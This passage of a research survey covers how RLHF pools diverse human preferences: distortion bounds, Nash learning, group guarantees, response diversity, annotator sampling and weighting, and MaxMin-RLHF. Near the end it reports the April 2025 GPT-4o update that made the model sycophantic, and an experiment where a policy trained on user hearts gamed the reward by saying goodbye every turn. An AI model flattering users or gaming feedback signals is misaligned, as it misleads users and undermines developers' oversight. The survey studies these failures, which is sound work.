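D(s) = (s / 2) · (1 + e^(−s)) / (1 − e^(−s))

| Method | Policy free to change | KL limit on the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, one comparison per person | At least D(s) | At least D(s) |
| Nash learning | D(s) | D(s) |
| RLHF | At most D(s)², and at least about s when s is large | Can grow exponentially with s |

At s = 4.6, D(s) is 2.34 and its square is 5.5. Nash learning is then guaranteed to achieve at least 43% of the best possible average utility, while unrestricted RLHF is guaranteed only 18%. These are worst-case figures, and a typical population may lose much less.

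The proof for Nash learning rests on fitting straight lines around the logistic curve. The curve is steepest at zero, where its slope is L = 1/4. A straight line from the middle of the curve to its value at s has a smaller slope, ℓ = (σ(s) − 1/2) / s. If U is average utility, these two slopes limit how often one policy's responses can beat another's:

P(π beats π*) − 1/2 ≤ s · [L · U(π) − ℓ · U(π*)]

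Let π be the Nash policy and π* the policy with the highest average utility. The Nash policy wins at least half the time against every alternative, so the left side is at least zero and U(π*) / U(π) is at most L/ℓ, which equals D(s). RLHF doesn't guarantee this win rate against every alternative. It picks the response with the highest average win rate, so the proof has to compare both that response and the one with the highest average utility to the average candidate. This uses the inequality twice, which squares the factor.

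No method can do better than D(s) from one comparison per person, because two quite different situations can produce the same data. Suppose s is 4.6 and 19% of people value one special response at 1 and all the others at 0. The remaining 81% value the special response at 0 and all the others at 0.1. The minority chooses much more reliably than the majority, which offsets its smaller size, so every comparison comes out at almost exactly 50–50. The special response has an average utility of 0.19, compared with 0.08 for any other, but no method can identify it from the comparisons.

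### The effect of mismatched comparisons

RLHF's exponential bound arises when annotators mostly compare responses with one that the policy will hardly ever write. Suppose 95% of people value A at 0.2, B at 0 and C at 1, while 5% value only B, at 1. On average A is worth 0.19 and B 0.05. But at s = 4.6, B beats C in 5.9% of comparisons and A beats C in 4.8%, because the few people who like B almost always choose it. If nearly all comparisons involve C, the reward model scores B above A. This does no harm if the policy can switch to C, which is better than both. If the KL limit keeps the policy away from C, it will move towards B and lose almost three quarters of the utility A would have provided.

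A developer could create this situation by reusing comparisons of another chatbot's responses. Gölz and colleagues also show that RLHF's distortion has no upper limit if the two responses in a pair are not drawn independently, whereas the bound for Nash learning still holds.

*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, a later paper by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, is much more favourable to RLHF and concludes that it does not usually break down just because users differ. The paper analyses a version of RLHF that clips extreme rewards, and shows that the exponential loss comes from the mismatch between the compared responses and those of the starting policy. If the mismatch, measured as the logarithm of the ratio between the two sets of probabilities, is at most B, the distortion in a representative case is proportional to s · B, apart from logarithmic factors. With no mismatch it is proportional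 to s, which is within a constant factor of the best any method can do. For a developer, this makes it more urgent to collect comparisons of the current model's own responses than to abandon pooling.

### Guarantees for each group

Average utility can be high even when particular groups get poor results. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends the guarantee to every group on a list chosen in advance. Its method, GLHF, needs only one comparison from each person and trains one policy that takes a user's group memberships into account.

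If the groups don't overlap, a developer can run Nash learning on each one. But a 70-year-old programmer belongs to both "over 65" and "programmers" and can receive only one response. Treating each combination of memberships as a separate group would work in principle, but ten groups can produce 1,024 combinations, most with too few people to learn from. GLHF instead keeps a policy for each group, combines the policies of all the groups a person belongs to, and updates those policies after that person compares responses.

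With enough data, no group prefers any fixed policy to GLHF's by more than a small margin, on average over its members. By the same straight-line argument, each group's distortion is then at most D(s), measured against the best fixed policy for that group. The margin of error shrinks with the number of comparisons from the group, so the smallest group determines how much data the developer needs. The number of groups matters far less, because the bound depends only on its logarithm.

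Groups whose members agree get a better guarantee. Suppose a group's members would get an average utility of 0.8 from the best single policy for the group, and 0.9 if each got their personal favourite. At s = 4.6, the loss beyond statistical error is at most (2.34 − 1) × 0.1, or 0.13, so the group gets at least 0.67 and its distortion is at most 1.2. If all members share a favourite that the policy is free to choose, the distortion approaches 1.

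Brodkey and colleagues tested GLHF on people's ratings of four coffees. They simulated one comparison per person for training and used held-out ratings to measure utility. The worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.08 under GLHF, compared with 1.28 under Nash learning. This is a useful check on the theory, but choosing among four coffees is far simpler than writing answers to arbitrary prompts. The guarantee also covers only groups that the developer has listed and can identify when the system is in use, so it doesn't protect people who lose out along a division that nobody listed.

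### How far the case for pooling holds up

Pooling is simple because a developer doesn't have to record who made each comparison, decide which groups matter or divide scarce data among them. The theorems support pooling to a surprising extent. With one comparison per person, even the best method can lose a factor of D(s), and Oko and colleagues show that pooled RLHF comes within a constant factor of this when the comparisons match the policy. Much of the loss comes from asking each person for only one comparison. Discarding annotators' identities adds nothing to that loss if the system must treat everyone alike.

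Distortion compares a method with the best policy that ignores who the user is. Brodkey and colleagues give an example with two equally common types of people, one that values only the first response and one that values only the second. Every policy that treats them alike achieves an average utility of 0.5, so every such policy has a perfect distortion of 1. A policy that could tell the two types apart would achieve an average utility of 1. A good distortion bound therefore cannot show that pooling is better than a model that distinguishes users.

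Another argument for pooling is that people often agree. If 90% of group 1 and 70% of group 2 prefer y to another response, the pooled preference for y is between 70% and 90%, so y scores higher whatever the groups' shares. The mix of annotators can reverse the ranking of two responses only when the groups' majorities prefer different ones, or when comparisons with other responses affect the scores. Halpern and colleagues note that standard methods have worked well on tasks where annotators largely agree. In the comparison described earlier, experts and the general public gave opposite verdicts on only 4.5% of pairs, which suggests that such tasks are common. When people agree, the main theoretical threat is the shared scoring rule, which can override even a unanimous preference.

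Pooling also makes sense when annotators are trying to apply the same standard and differ only through error. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a pooled model ranks responses by average utility if people's deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every response, under a mild further condition. Random mistakes about which summary is more accurate might come close to meeting these conditions. The Pell Grant example does not meet them, because the disagreement is concentrated on one response and comes from a real difference in circumstances. A developer can therefore justify pooling judgements of accuracy but not judgements of advice that affects rich and poor students differently, even within the same chatbot.

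None of these arguments helps when the annotators differ systematically from the users. The distortion bounds assume that the people making comparisons are a random sample of the people the policy serves. If every annotator values only response A and every user values only response B, both RLHF and Nash learning will choose A, and the users will get nothing they value. Reweighting the annotators can correct the proportions of groups in the data, but it can't add the preferences of a missing group.

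## Preferences that the offered responses cannot reveal

Even annotators who match the users perfectly can only choose between the responses a developer shows them. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues at Meta) gives the example of someone who tells a chatbot "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one about how healing takes time. If the language model writes only secular replies, religious annotators will pick the one they mind least, and the data will contain no sign that they wanted something else.

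Suppose a reward model scores a reply as q + w·s, where q measures how kind and clear the reply is, s is 1 for a religious reply and 0 for a secular one, and w is the value placed on religious content. The gap between two replies is then

r(x, y) − r(x, y′) = (q − q′) + w (s − s′)

If both replies are secular, s − s′ is zero, so w drops out of the loss. A w of 3 and a w of −3 then fit the comparisons equally well, however many people take part. The reward model will still score any religious reply it is given later, but that score will come from comparisons on other prompts or from the language model used to initialise the reward model.

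### How alike language models' responses are

This problem matters only if language models leave out responses that people want. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) put 100 open-ended requests to 25 language models, 50 times each. They converted each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then compared the lists on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The average similarity between responses from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto, word for word, for a self-help page.

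These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how similar different answers to the same question usually are. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) examined pairs of responses that answered the same prompt with different ideas. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs had similarity scores above 0.8, the level that Jiang and colleagues had treated as a sign of convergence. The pairs in Jiang and colleagues' study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the effect remained. But that study had no human answers for comparison.

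In *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026) compared the similarity of model responses and human answers to 390 prompts in 13 languages. Most prompts had about three human answers. Average similarity was 0.86 between responses from the same model, 0.75 between responses from different models and 0.66 between answers from different people. Responses from different models were more alike than answers from different people in every language except Basque. A developer who draws candidate responses from several models therefore gets more variety than one model provides, but less than several people would provide.

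RLHF may cause some of this uniformity. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) proves that when groups' preferences conflict, the KL penalty lets the model give the majority's preferred response at a far higher rate than the share of people who prefer it. Suppose 60% of people prefer a secular reply to a religious one, and the original model writes each half the time. The reward gap is log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. With a KL penalty of strength 0.1, the ideal policy favours the secular reply by odds of 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, so 98% of its replies are secular.

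Before training, half of all random pairs of replies would have included one of each kind, but now only about 3% do. Collecting new comparisons of the current policy's responses can therefore leave the next reward model with little evidence of a minority's preferences, even though it helps against overoptimisation.

### What 15,000 people chose

Responses can be similar in wording or subject and still express different values, so Zhang and colleagues measured values directly. The polling company YouGov recruited a nationally representative sample of 3,000 adults in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as "Help me talk to my mom", and chose between four responses to each. One was a Llama model's ordinary response. The researchers chose the other three by hand from responses that Llama wrote to reflect different values.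 Two came from opposite ends of a value dimension, and the third was balanced between them.

The main analysis used two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values, such as religion, family and deference to authority, to secular-rational values, which emphasise reason and individual choice. The other runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, such as autonomy and tolerance. A choice scored 1 if it was secular-rational or self-expressive, 0.5 if balanced, and 0 if traditional or survival-oriented. Each person's position was their average score on each dimension. These positions varied widely within every country but very little between countries, perhaps because the prompts were not political.

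The researchers then had 21 language models answer the same prompts and used GPT-4o to judge which side of the balanced response each answer fell on. In English, nearly all the models' average scores were on the secular-rational and self-expression side. The models varied slightly more in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some gave more traditional and survival-oriented answers in Hindi.

According to the paper, the English responses matched the preference scores of only 41% of people. The researchers took the lowest model score on each of the two dimensions and counted the people who scored at least that high on both. This method can overstate the match because it counts people as matched even if they scored higher than every model, and because one unusual model can extend the range for all 21.

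However, the calculation leaves out every choice of the ordinary Llama response, which people picked 61% of the time in the United States and 35% in India. The researchers excluded these choices because the ordinary response usually leaned towards self-expression or secular-rational values, so that side often had two of the four options. But these choices also suggest that many people like what chatbots already write. When the researchers included them, scores shifted towards self-expression but still varied widely.

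Each person's position also depends on very few choices. About 70% of the prompts concerned these two dimensions, so 20 prompts provide roughly seven choices on each, and a typical American had fewer than three left after the exclusion. With so few choices, even random ones would produce a wide spread of positions. Suppose everybody chose at random between the three selected responses, three times on each dimension, and the lowest model score was 0.5 on both. Then 63% of people would reach 0.5 on any one dimension and 40% would reach it on both, almost the same as the reported 41%. The survey shows that people often choose traditional responses when they can, but the 41% figure is a poor guide to how many people have stable values that chatbots match.

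### Training on ordinary responses

Zhang and colleagues tested how uniform candidate responses affect training by preparing three sets of responses to the opening prompts from PRISM. The first set came from a Llama model prompted in the ordinary way, the second contained PRISM's original responses from 21 models, and the third came from Llama with an instruction to vary the values expressed. GPT-4o then simulated an annotator who cared about a single value, for example by always choosing the most traditional response.

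The researchers used these choices to steer two Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, towards each value. They tried four methods: putting ten examples in the prompt, supervised fine-tuning (training the model to imitate the chosen responses), DPO, and GRPO (a reinforcement-learning algorithm). The same judge compared each steered model with the original. A win rate of 50% means no overall movement towards the value. The table gives the win rates for the larger model trained with DPO.

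| Value | Ordinary responses, one model | Ordinary responses, 21 models | Varied responses, one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 51.0% | 51.9% | 64.0% |
| Traditional | 49.8% | 52.9% | 81.6% |
| Self-expression | 59.0% | 61.5% | 87.1% |
| Survival | 58.1% | 60.0% | 85.2% |

The full results with ordinary responses are more mixed than the paper's summary, which reports that all four methods failed. No method exceeded a win rate of 53% for secular-rational values or 62% for traditional ones. But DPO reached 68% for self-expression values with the smaller model, and GRPO reached 65% for survival values with PRISM's responses. The failure on secular-rational values also matters less, since the models already favoured them. The clearest failure was prompting with one model's ordinary responses as examples of survival values, which moved both models away from those values, to win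 rates of 40% and 43%.

Varied responses gave the best result in 31 of the 32 combinations of value, method and model size. Some of the GRPO comparisons are unfair, because the researchers often had to use a stronger KL penalty with ordinary responses to stop the models from collapsing into refusals. But a large gap remained where the penalties were equal. For traditional values, the smaller model reached 51% with ordinary responses from one model and 83% with varied ones.

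An obvious objection is that an AI judge, GPT-4o, made all the choices. It agreed with the researchers' labels about 86% of the time on traditional versus secular-rational values and 78% on survival versus self-expression. The researchers reply that the same judge chose the training responses and graded the results, so the experiment tests whether a method can learn the judge's preferences, even if these differ from people's. This defends the negative result well, especially as a judge with a single aim should be easier to learn from than a person. It is less convincing for the positive result, because a model could learn to write what GPT-4o considers traditional without satisfying people who hold traditional values. The experiments also didn't train a separate reward model, so they test how one would learn only indirectly, through DPO's implicit reward model.

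### Asking for responses that differ

Developers usually sample each response from a language model independently of the others. Zhang and colleagues propose negatively correlated sampling, in which one kind of response in a set makes another of the same kind less likely. They prompt one model to write four responses at once that "represent diverse values", without naming any values.

They measured coverage, the share of occasions on which at least one of the four responses expressed a given value. Averaged over the models, coverage rose from 15% to 60% for traditional values and from 30% to 53% for survival values. Making the choice of words more random did not reliably raise coverage. Troshin and Fokkens (2025), in *Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses*, also found that generating several candidates together, or one after another with the earlier ones included in the prompt, gave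 more diversity than independent sampling at comparable quality.

Negative correlation alone can't explain such a large gain. Suppose 4% of ordinary responses to every prompt are traditional. A set of four independent responses then includes a traditional one 15% of the time (1 − 0.96⁴). Even if no set contained more than one, coverage would rise only to 16% (4 × 4%). Coverage of 60% requires at least 15% of all responses to be traditional, so the instruction must also have made them much more common.

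A developer could get the same coverage by drawing 23 ordinary responses per prompt, but only if the 4% rate applied to every prompt. If the model never gives a bereaved user a religious response, drawing more ordinary responses will not produce one.

The researchers chose the study's two value dimensions in advance, which limits what it can establish about other preferences. They respond that training data should at least reveal divisions as broad as these. They had also run an exploratory study in which about 200 people in each country could write the responses they would have preferred, and these two dimensions stood out.

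The researchers acknowledge that they have weaker evidence, mostly examples, that varied responses help with other kinds of preference. When a user who was procrastinating asked to chat, all four of GPT-4o's ordinary replies began with "Of course!", while its varied replies ranged from praising a slower pace of life to suggesting five minutes of work. The instruction still depends on the model to identify which values exist, and it doesn't prompt for differences in length or humour, which people may care about just as much.

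### The Community Alignment dataset

Zhang and colleagues used this method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. About two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. Annotators chose their favourite of four responses and explained their choice for 44% of the comparisons. They were told to rely only on their own opinion, whereas InstructGPT's contractors followed OpenAI's criteria.

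At least ten people judged the same responses for each of 2,582 prompts. Researchers can use these shared judgements to measure how much people disagree and to compare voting rules on real preferences, which they cannot do with PRISM's self-written prompts. The median annotator also completed 26 conversations, compared with 6 in PRISM, which gives researchers more data for testing methods that adapt to individuals.

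Jiang and colleagues collected even more judgements per item, with 25 people rating each response. The scores of six leading reward models correlated less strongly with the average human rating on responses that people disagreed about. The correlation was also weaker on responses of similar quality, but part of that drop is expected, because a narrower range of ratings lowers a correlation even when a model's errors stay the same size.

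Community Alignment's annotators are not a representative sample. People over 55 had trouble with the annotation software and often needed help by video call, everyone needed some English to follow the instructions, and 69% of the Indian annotators were men. The researchers therefore identified a subset of 2,215 people who roughly match the target proportions for age, gender and ethnicity, but not for education.

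Deliberately varied responses may also differ from those a deployed chatbot gives, and this mismatch can make a reward model less accurate. Varied responses can sound artificial too. Given ten of them as examples, the smaller Llama model began its answer to a question about organic food with "From a critical and nuanced perspective" and called itself a critical thinker. The instructions for Community Alignment rule out such openings.

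The dataset also includes an ordinary Llama response among the four options in the first turn of each conversation, so annotators can choose it over all the varied ones. Later turns offer only varied responses. To test the concern directly, researchers could train one reward model on ordinary responses and another on varied ones, then compare how well each predicts people's choices between a deployed chatbot's responses.

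How much the difference matters depends on how the developer plans to use the reward model. If the chatbot will offer religious comfort to users who want it, comparisons that include such replies are close to its intended use. If it will give everyone the same kind of reply, many of those comparisons will include responses it rarely writes, but without them the developer would not know how many people wanted something else.

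## Choosing and weighting the annotators

A developer with a budget for 10,000 comparisons could ask 40 people to make 250 each or 10,000 people to make one each. The larger group gives a much better estimate of how well a reward model will perform for people outside the sample.

### How many people to ask

Barreto and colleagues put numbers on this difference. Suppose a developer draws m people at random from the target population and gets n comparisons from each. Take any one reward model, chosen without looking at these comparisons. Let ε be the gap between its average loss on the sample and its average loss over the whole population, on a scale where losses run from 0 to 1. With probability at least 1 − δ,

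ε ≤ [g + √(g² + 18gm(W/n + B))] / (3m), where g = log(2/δ)

W, the within-person variance, is how much the loss varies between one person's comparisons, averaged over people. B, the between-person variance, is how much people's average losses differ. The formula divides W by n but not B, so extra comparisons from the same people don't reduce the variance that comes from differences between people.

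The table uses W = 0.04, B = 0.01 and δ = 0.05. The last column gives the standard error, √((W/n + B)/m), which is a typical error rather than a guaranteed limit.

| Annotators | Comparisons each | Bound on ε | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 250 | 0.084 | 0.016 |
| 40 | Unlimited | 0.084 | 0.016 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.011 | 0.004 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.006 | 0.002 |

With 40 annotators, even unlimited comparisons would barely change either figure. The bound is conservative for such a small group, and about three quarters of it would remain if the model predicted everyone equally well. But the standard error also falls by a factor of seven when the number of annotators rises from 40 to 10,000.

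For a fixed budget, the bound is lowest when each person makes a single comparison. This is expensive but possible: *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* reports about 24,000 comparisons of chatbots from 23,404 people. Each task took roughly 15 minutes, including a conversation with both chatbots, and pay was £9 an hour, so each comparison cost about £2.25 in pay. A developer may still want several comparisons from each person, because a single choice cannot show whether someone is consistent or what that person in particular likes.

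A small ε means the developer knows the model's loss accurately, but the loss may still be high. Suppose half of all people always choose blunt answers and the other half always choose tactful ones. A reward model that gives blunt and tactful answers the same score has the same loss for everyone on every comparison. W and B are both zero, even though the model doesn't predict anyone's choices.

Developers also pick the reward model that fits the data best, so its loss on the sample makes it look better than it is. Barreto and colleagues' other bound accounts for this by limiting how much worse the chosen model can be than the best one available. If N is the number of meaningfully different models to choose from, g becomes log(2N/δ) and the whole bound doubles, apart from a small allowance for treating similar models as one. With a million models and the same variances, the limit for 40 annotators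 is 0.64, which is nearly useless on a scale from 0 to 1, but it falls to 0.057 for 1,000 annotators and 0.028 for 10,000.

Qiu (2024), in *Representative Social Choice*, treats the problem as a vote. Each data point pairs a random person with a random yes-or-no issue, such as whether one response is better than another. The system must then settle every issue, including those that nobody in the sample judged. Let ε be the largest acceptable gap between the share of sampled choices that a set of decisions matches and the share it would match in the whole population. To keep every candidate within this gap, with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to have

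S ≥ (c/ε²) · V · (log V + log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))

where S is the number of person–issue pairs. V is the VC dimension, a measure of flexibility: the largest number of issues on which the candidates can between them produce every possible combination of answers. Because Qiu leaves the constant c unspecified, the formula gives proportions but no actual sample size. With V = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, halving ε from 0.1 to 0.05 takes 4.2 times as many pairs, and doubling V takes 2.1 times as many. A reward model with billions of parameters is likely to have a V so large that the formula would demand more data than anyone has collected, so its main use is to show how the requirement grows.

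None of these bounds depends on the population's size, so a random sample of 10,000 people is as informative about a billion users as about a million. But the bounds all assume that developers draw people from the target population. If a developer recruits all 10,000 through one freelancing site, the figure of 0.006 applies only to that site's users.

### Weighting annotators to match the population

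Survey researchers have long had to work with samples that don't match the population, and one of their standard corrections is post-stratification. It divides people into groups and gives each member of a group the weight

weight = group's share of the population / group's share of the sample

Suppose two groups are equally common in the population but make up 20% and 80% of the annotators. The weights are 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for the underrepresented group and 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for the overrepresented one. To train a reward model, the developer multiplies the loss on each comparison by the annotator's weight. If some annotators make more comparisons than others, the sample shares should count comparisons rather than people. In the earlier two-group example, these weights raise the average preference for y from 34% to the correct 55%, which reverses the model's ranking.

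In *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025) copy annotations instead of weighting the loss. They multiply the weights by a constant, round them to whole numbers and repeat each annotation that many times. For example, multiplying weights of 2.5 and 0.625 by 1.6 gives 4 and 1, so each annotation from the smaller group would appear four times.

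They tested the method on 3,000 tweets, using 12 human judgements of each to estimate how often people would call it offensive. They then simulated a population split equally between two types of people. One type was less likely than average to call any given tweet offensive and the other was more likely, by the same margin, which ranged from 5 to 30 percentage points. The table shows how many simulated annotators of each type judged every tweet. The last column gives the resulting error in the average label at the widest margin, ignoring tweets whose probabilities would go below 0% or above 100%.

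| Training set | Less sensitive | More sensitive | Error in average label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representative | 6 | 6 | 0 points |
| Unbalanced | 6 | 3 | −10 points |
| More unbalanced | 9 | 3 | −15 points |
| Adjusted | 6 | 3, each counted twice | 0 points |

Eckman and colleagues trained a small language model on each set to predict whether a tweet was offensive. With the unbalanced sets, its probabilities were further from the true proportions, and the error grew as the difference between the two types grew. With the adjusted set, the error stayed close to the representative set's. The models' yes-or-no classifications were about equally accurate in all four cases, probably because a shift of 10 or 15 points changes the classification only for tweets that already divide people almost evenly. In RLHF, the size of a reward gap affects how far training moves the policy, so errors in the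 probabilities can matter even when the ranking is right.

The method did not help with hate speech, which annotators reported in only about 17% of judgements. Over part of the range, models trained on the unbalanced and adjusted sets had lower errors than the model trained on the representative set. When the researchers kept only tweets on which 40% to 60% of people had said yes, the adjusted set did better than the unbalanced ones for both offensive language and hate speech.

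The experiment's conditions favoured weighting because the simulated annotators differed only by type and every annotator's type was known. It also concerned labels for single tweets, not comparisons between responses.

### What weights can't correct

A group with no annotators has a sample share of zero, so the formula would divide by zero. The developer can merge the missing group with a similar one, but this assumes the two have the same preferences.

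When only a few annotators come from a group, large weights magnify their individual quirks. A common approximation for the effective sample size is (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights). If two groups are the same size in the population but supply 20% and 80% of 1,000 annotators, the weighted sample is about as precise as a representative sample of 640 people. With a split of 5% and 95%, the effective sample size falls to 190. Copying annotations has the same drawback, because the copies add no new opinions.

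Weights also help only if the characteristics that define the groups predict people's choices. If they don't, weighting makes the estimate less precise without reducing the bias. Raj found that demographic traits explained almost none of the differences in how PRISM participants used the rating scale, so weighting by demographics may not help, though these traits could still explain more of the differences in which responses participants prefer. Eckman and colleagues advise developers to look for traits that affect both people's willingness to annotate and the labels they give. To weight by those traits, developers need reliable population figures and truthful answers from annotators, who sometimes misreport their own traits.

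Weighting by a relevant trait can still fail if the sampled members of a group are unlike the rest. Suppose 50% of people over 65 like long answers, but 80% of the over-65s on a freelancing site do, because the site attracts keen readers. Giving these annotators more weight brings the sample's age mix closer to the population's, but it also gives more weight to an estimate for older people that is still 30 points too high.

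Using several traits at once creates many small groups. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* recruited by age, ethnicity and politics in the United States and the United Kingdom. This gave 22 groups but 96 possible combinations of traits, some of them rare. Instead of weighting each combination separately, its statistical model gives every chatbot a general score plus an adjustment for each age, ethnic and political group:

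score for a person = general score + (age + ethnicity + politics adjustments) / √3

The model learns the adjustments by partial pooling, which pulls them towards zero unless the data clearly support a difference. This makes estimates for small groups more stable, but it may understate how unusual their preferences are. The model then averages the adjustments, weighting each group by its share of the population. It also assumes that the adjustments are additive, so it cannot represent, for example, a preference that only young conservatives have.

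The developer must also decide which population to match. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* used census data, but a chatbot's users may be much younger than the country as a whole. This choice can change which model ranks first. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 and over. In the United Kingdom, it ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the older one.

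### Users as annotators

Asking the system's own users removes the need to guess who they are. But the users who respond may not be typical, and they may respond carelessly or reward something other than a good answer.

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether users of Meta's AI chatbot would give a response a heart. Users could give a heart to any response, but only about 0.1% of responses received one. Hearts were most common in conversations about recommendations, personal writing and emotional bonding with the chatbot, and people often used them to say goodbye. The researchers trained the model on a dataset of a million responses, in which they raised the share with hearts to 10%.

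Across ten versions of the chatbot, the model's average score on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate at which users sent hearts in live tests. This is good evidence that a reward model can generalise to new users, at least when it predicts an average over many users and the question is narrow, such as whether they will send a heart.

Han and colleagues then trained policies on a mixture of three rewards, for helpfulness, safety and hearts, and tried them on users:

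| Weight on hearts | Change in rate of hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase amounts to about 280 more hearts per million responses. In the training data, responses containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get a heart, and the policy with the highest weight began ending conversations for no reason, sometimes saying goodbye in every turn. Both policies trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions. The hearts reward model also gave low scores to justified refusals, because users seldom reward them. Filtering the data barely reduced this, so the researchers relied on the separate safety reward to offset it.

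The reported 95% confidence interval for the 9.7% increase runs from under 1% to almost 19%. This interval is probably too narrow because it treats every prompt as independent. The experiment assigned users, rather than individual prompts, to each policy, and messages from the same user tend to be alike.

Hearts leave out users who have an opinion but don't react. Comparison mode, in which a chatbot such as ChatGPT occasionally shows two responses and asks which is better, at least requests a choice. But users have no reason to read both responses carefully. *Users as Annotators* models this with an attentiveness level η between 0 and 1:

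P(user picks A) = 1/2 + η(p − 1/2)

where p is the probability that a fully attentive person picks A. A user with η = 0 picks at random.

To estimate attentiveness, the method uses a stronger language model to write one response and a weaker one to write the other. Suppose attentive people prefer the stronger model's response 98% of the time. Over 50 comparisons, a user with attentiveness η = 0.98 will pick the stronger model's response about 49 times, and a user with η = 0.2 about 30 times. The developer can then drop the users who seem least attentive. If the same model writes both responses, everyone picks each about half the time, so the developer can't tell users apart.

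The experiments simulated 400 users who each made 50 comparisons, and a reward model determined the attentive choices. The researchers removed the 20% of users who seemed least attentive and trained a language model on the remaining users' choices. The table gives the trained model's win rate against the original model for different pairs of models used to write the responses.

| Models that wrote the responses | Attentive preference for the stronger model | All users | After filtering | Filtering with known attentiveness |
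|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B and Qwen 0.5B | 98% | 58% | 64% | 67% |
| Qwen 7B and Llama 8B | 74% | 60% | 64% | 67% |
| Qwen 7B and itself | 50% | 59% | 59% | 67% |

Filtering raised the win rate by 1 to 6 points in the main tests, which covered two sets of prompts and two mixtures of users. However, the method assumes that all attentive users prefer the stronger model equally often. An attentive user who picks the stronger model's response 60% of the time, perhaps because they like short answers, produces the same pattern as a user with η = 0.2 would if attentive users always preferred that model. Filtering could therefore remove people with unusual tastes. *Users as Annotators* suggests clustering users or taking their prompts into account when this assumption fails, but neither is a complete solution.

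Developers have more ways to check hired annotators than to check ordinary users, including the repeated questions described earlier. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *How Humans Help LLMs* that repeated questions suit preferences better than checks against an expert's answers. Suppose 73% of people firmly prefer one response and 27% firmly prefer the other. A careful annotator agrees with a randomly chosen expert only 61% of the time, and someone who flips a coin agrees 50% of the time. Telling them apart with a 5% chance of error either way would take about 240 checks. On repeated questions, the careful annotator would always give the same answer, while a coin-flipper would match their earlier answers on five repeats only 3% of the time. Real annotators are less consistent than this, so the advantage is smaller in practice. Repetition is also hard to use with ordinary users, who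 choose their own prompts and have no obligation to answer anything twice.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Even a large test on the right population can mislead a developer if users reward the wrong behaviour. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the night of 27 April and the next day began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

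OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the influence of the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. Suppose, for example, that the main reward favours an honest reply over a flattering one by 1 point, and the user reward favours the flattering reply by 3 points. With a weight of 80% on the main reward and 20% on the user reward, the honest reply wins by 0.2 points. With weights of 70% and 30%, the flattering reply wins by 0.2 points, although neither reward model has changed.

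Before release, OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the evaluations used to approve a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

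Recruiting more representative users would probably not have prevented this, because the test participants were users and they liked the model. A thumbs-up records how someone feels about one response at the time, not whether the advice turned out well. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the problem on focusing too much on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. The expert testers were few and unrepresentative, but they came closer to noticing the problem because they were judging the model's behaviour as a whole.

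This account is OpenAI's own, and the company called it an early assessment. It did not publish a version of the model trained without the thumbs data, so it is unclear how much of the sycophancy came from users' ratings. Han and colleagues' test gives clearer evidence on this point because their policies differed only in the weight on hearts.

### Protecting the worst-off group

Matching the population's proportions does not help a minority that loses every vote. If 10% of users want the opposite of what everyone else wants, correct weights still produce a reward model that favours the other 90%. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, instead train the policy to do as well as possible for whichever group is worst off:

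maximise over π: min over u of E[r_u(x, y)] − β · KL(π, π₀)

Here r_u is the reward model for group u, and the last term is the usual penalty for moving away from the original policy.

If the developer doesn't know the groups, the method finds them by clustering. It starts with several reward models, then repeatedly assigns each annotator to the model that best predicts their choices and retrains each model on the choices of its assigned annotators. In each round of the policy training that follows, the method finds the group with the lowest average reward and updates the policy to raise that group's reward.

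To show the need for this, the researchers had GPT-4 play annotators from two groups with different preferences and trained a single pooled reward model. As one group came to outnumber the other, the model's accuracy for the smaller group fell below guessing:

| Ratio of groups | Accuracy, larger group | Accuracy, smaller group |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
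| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

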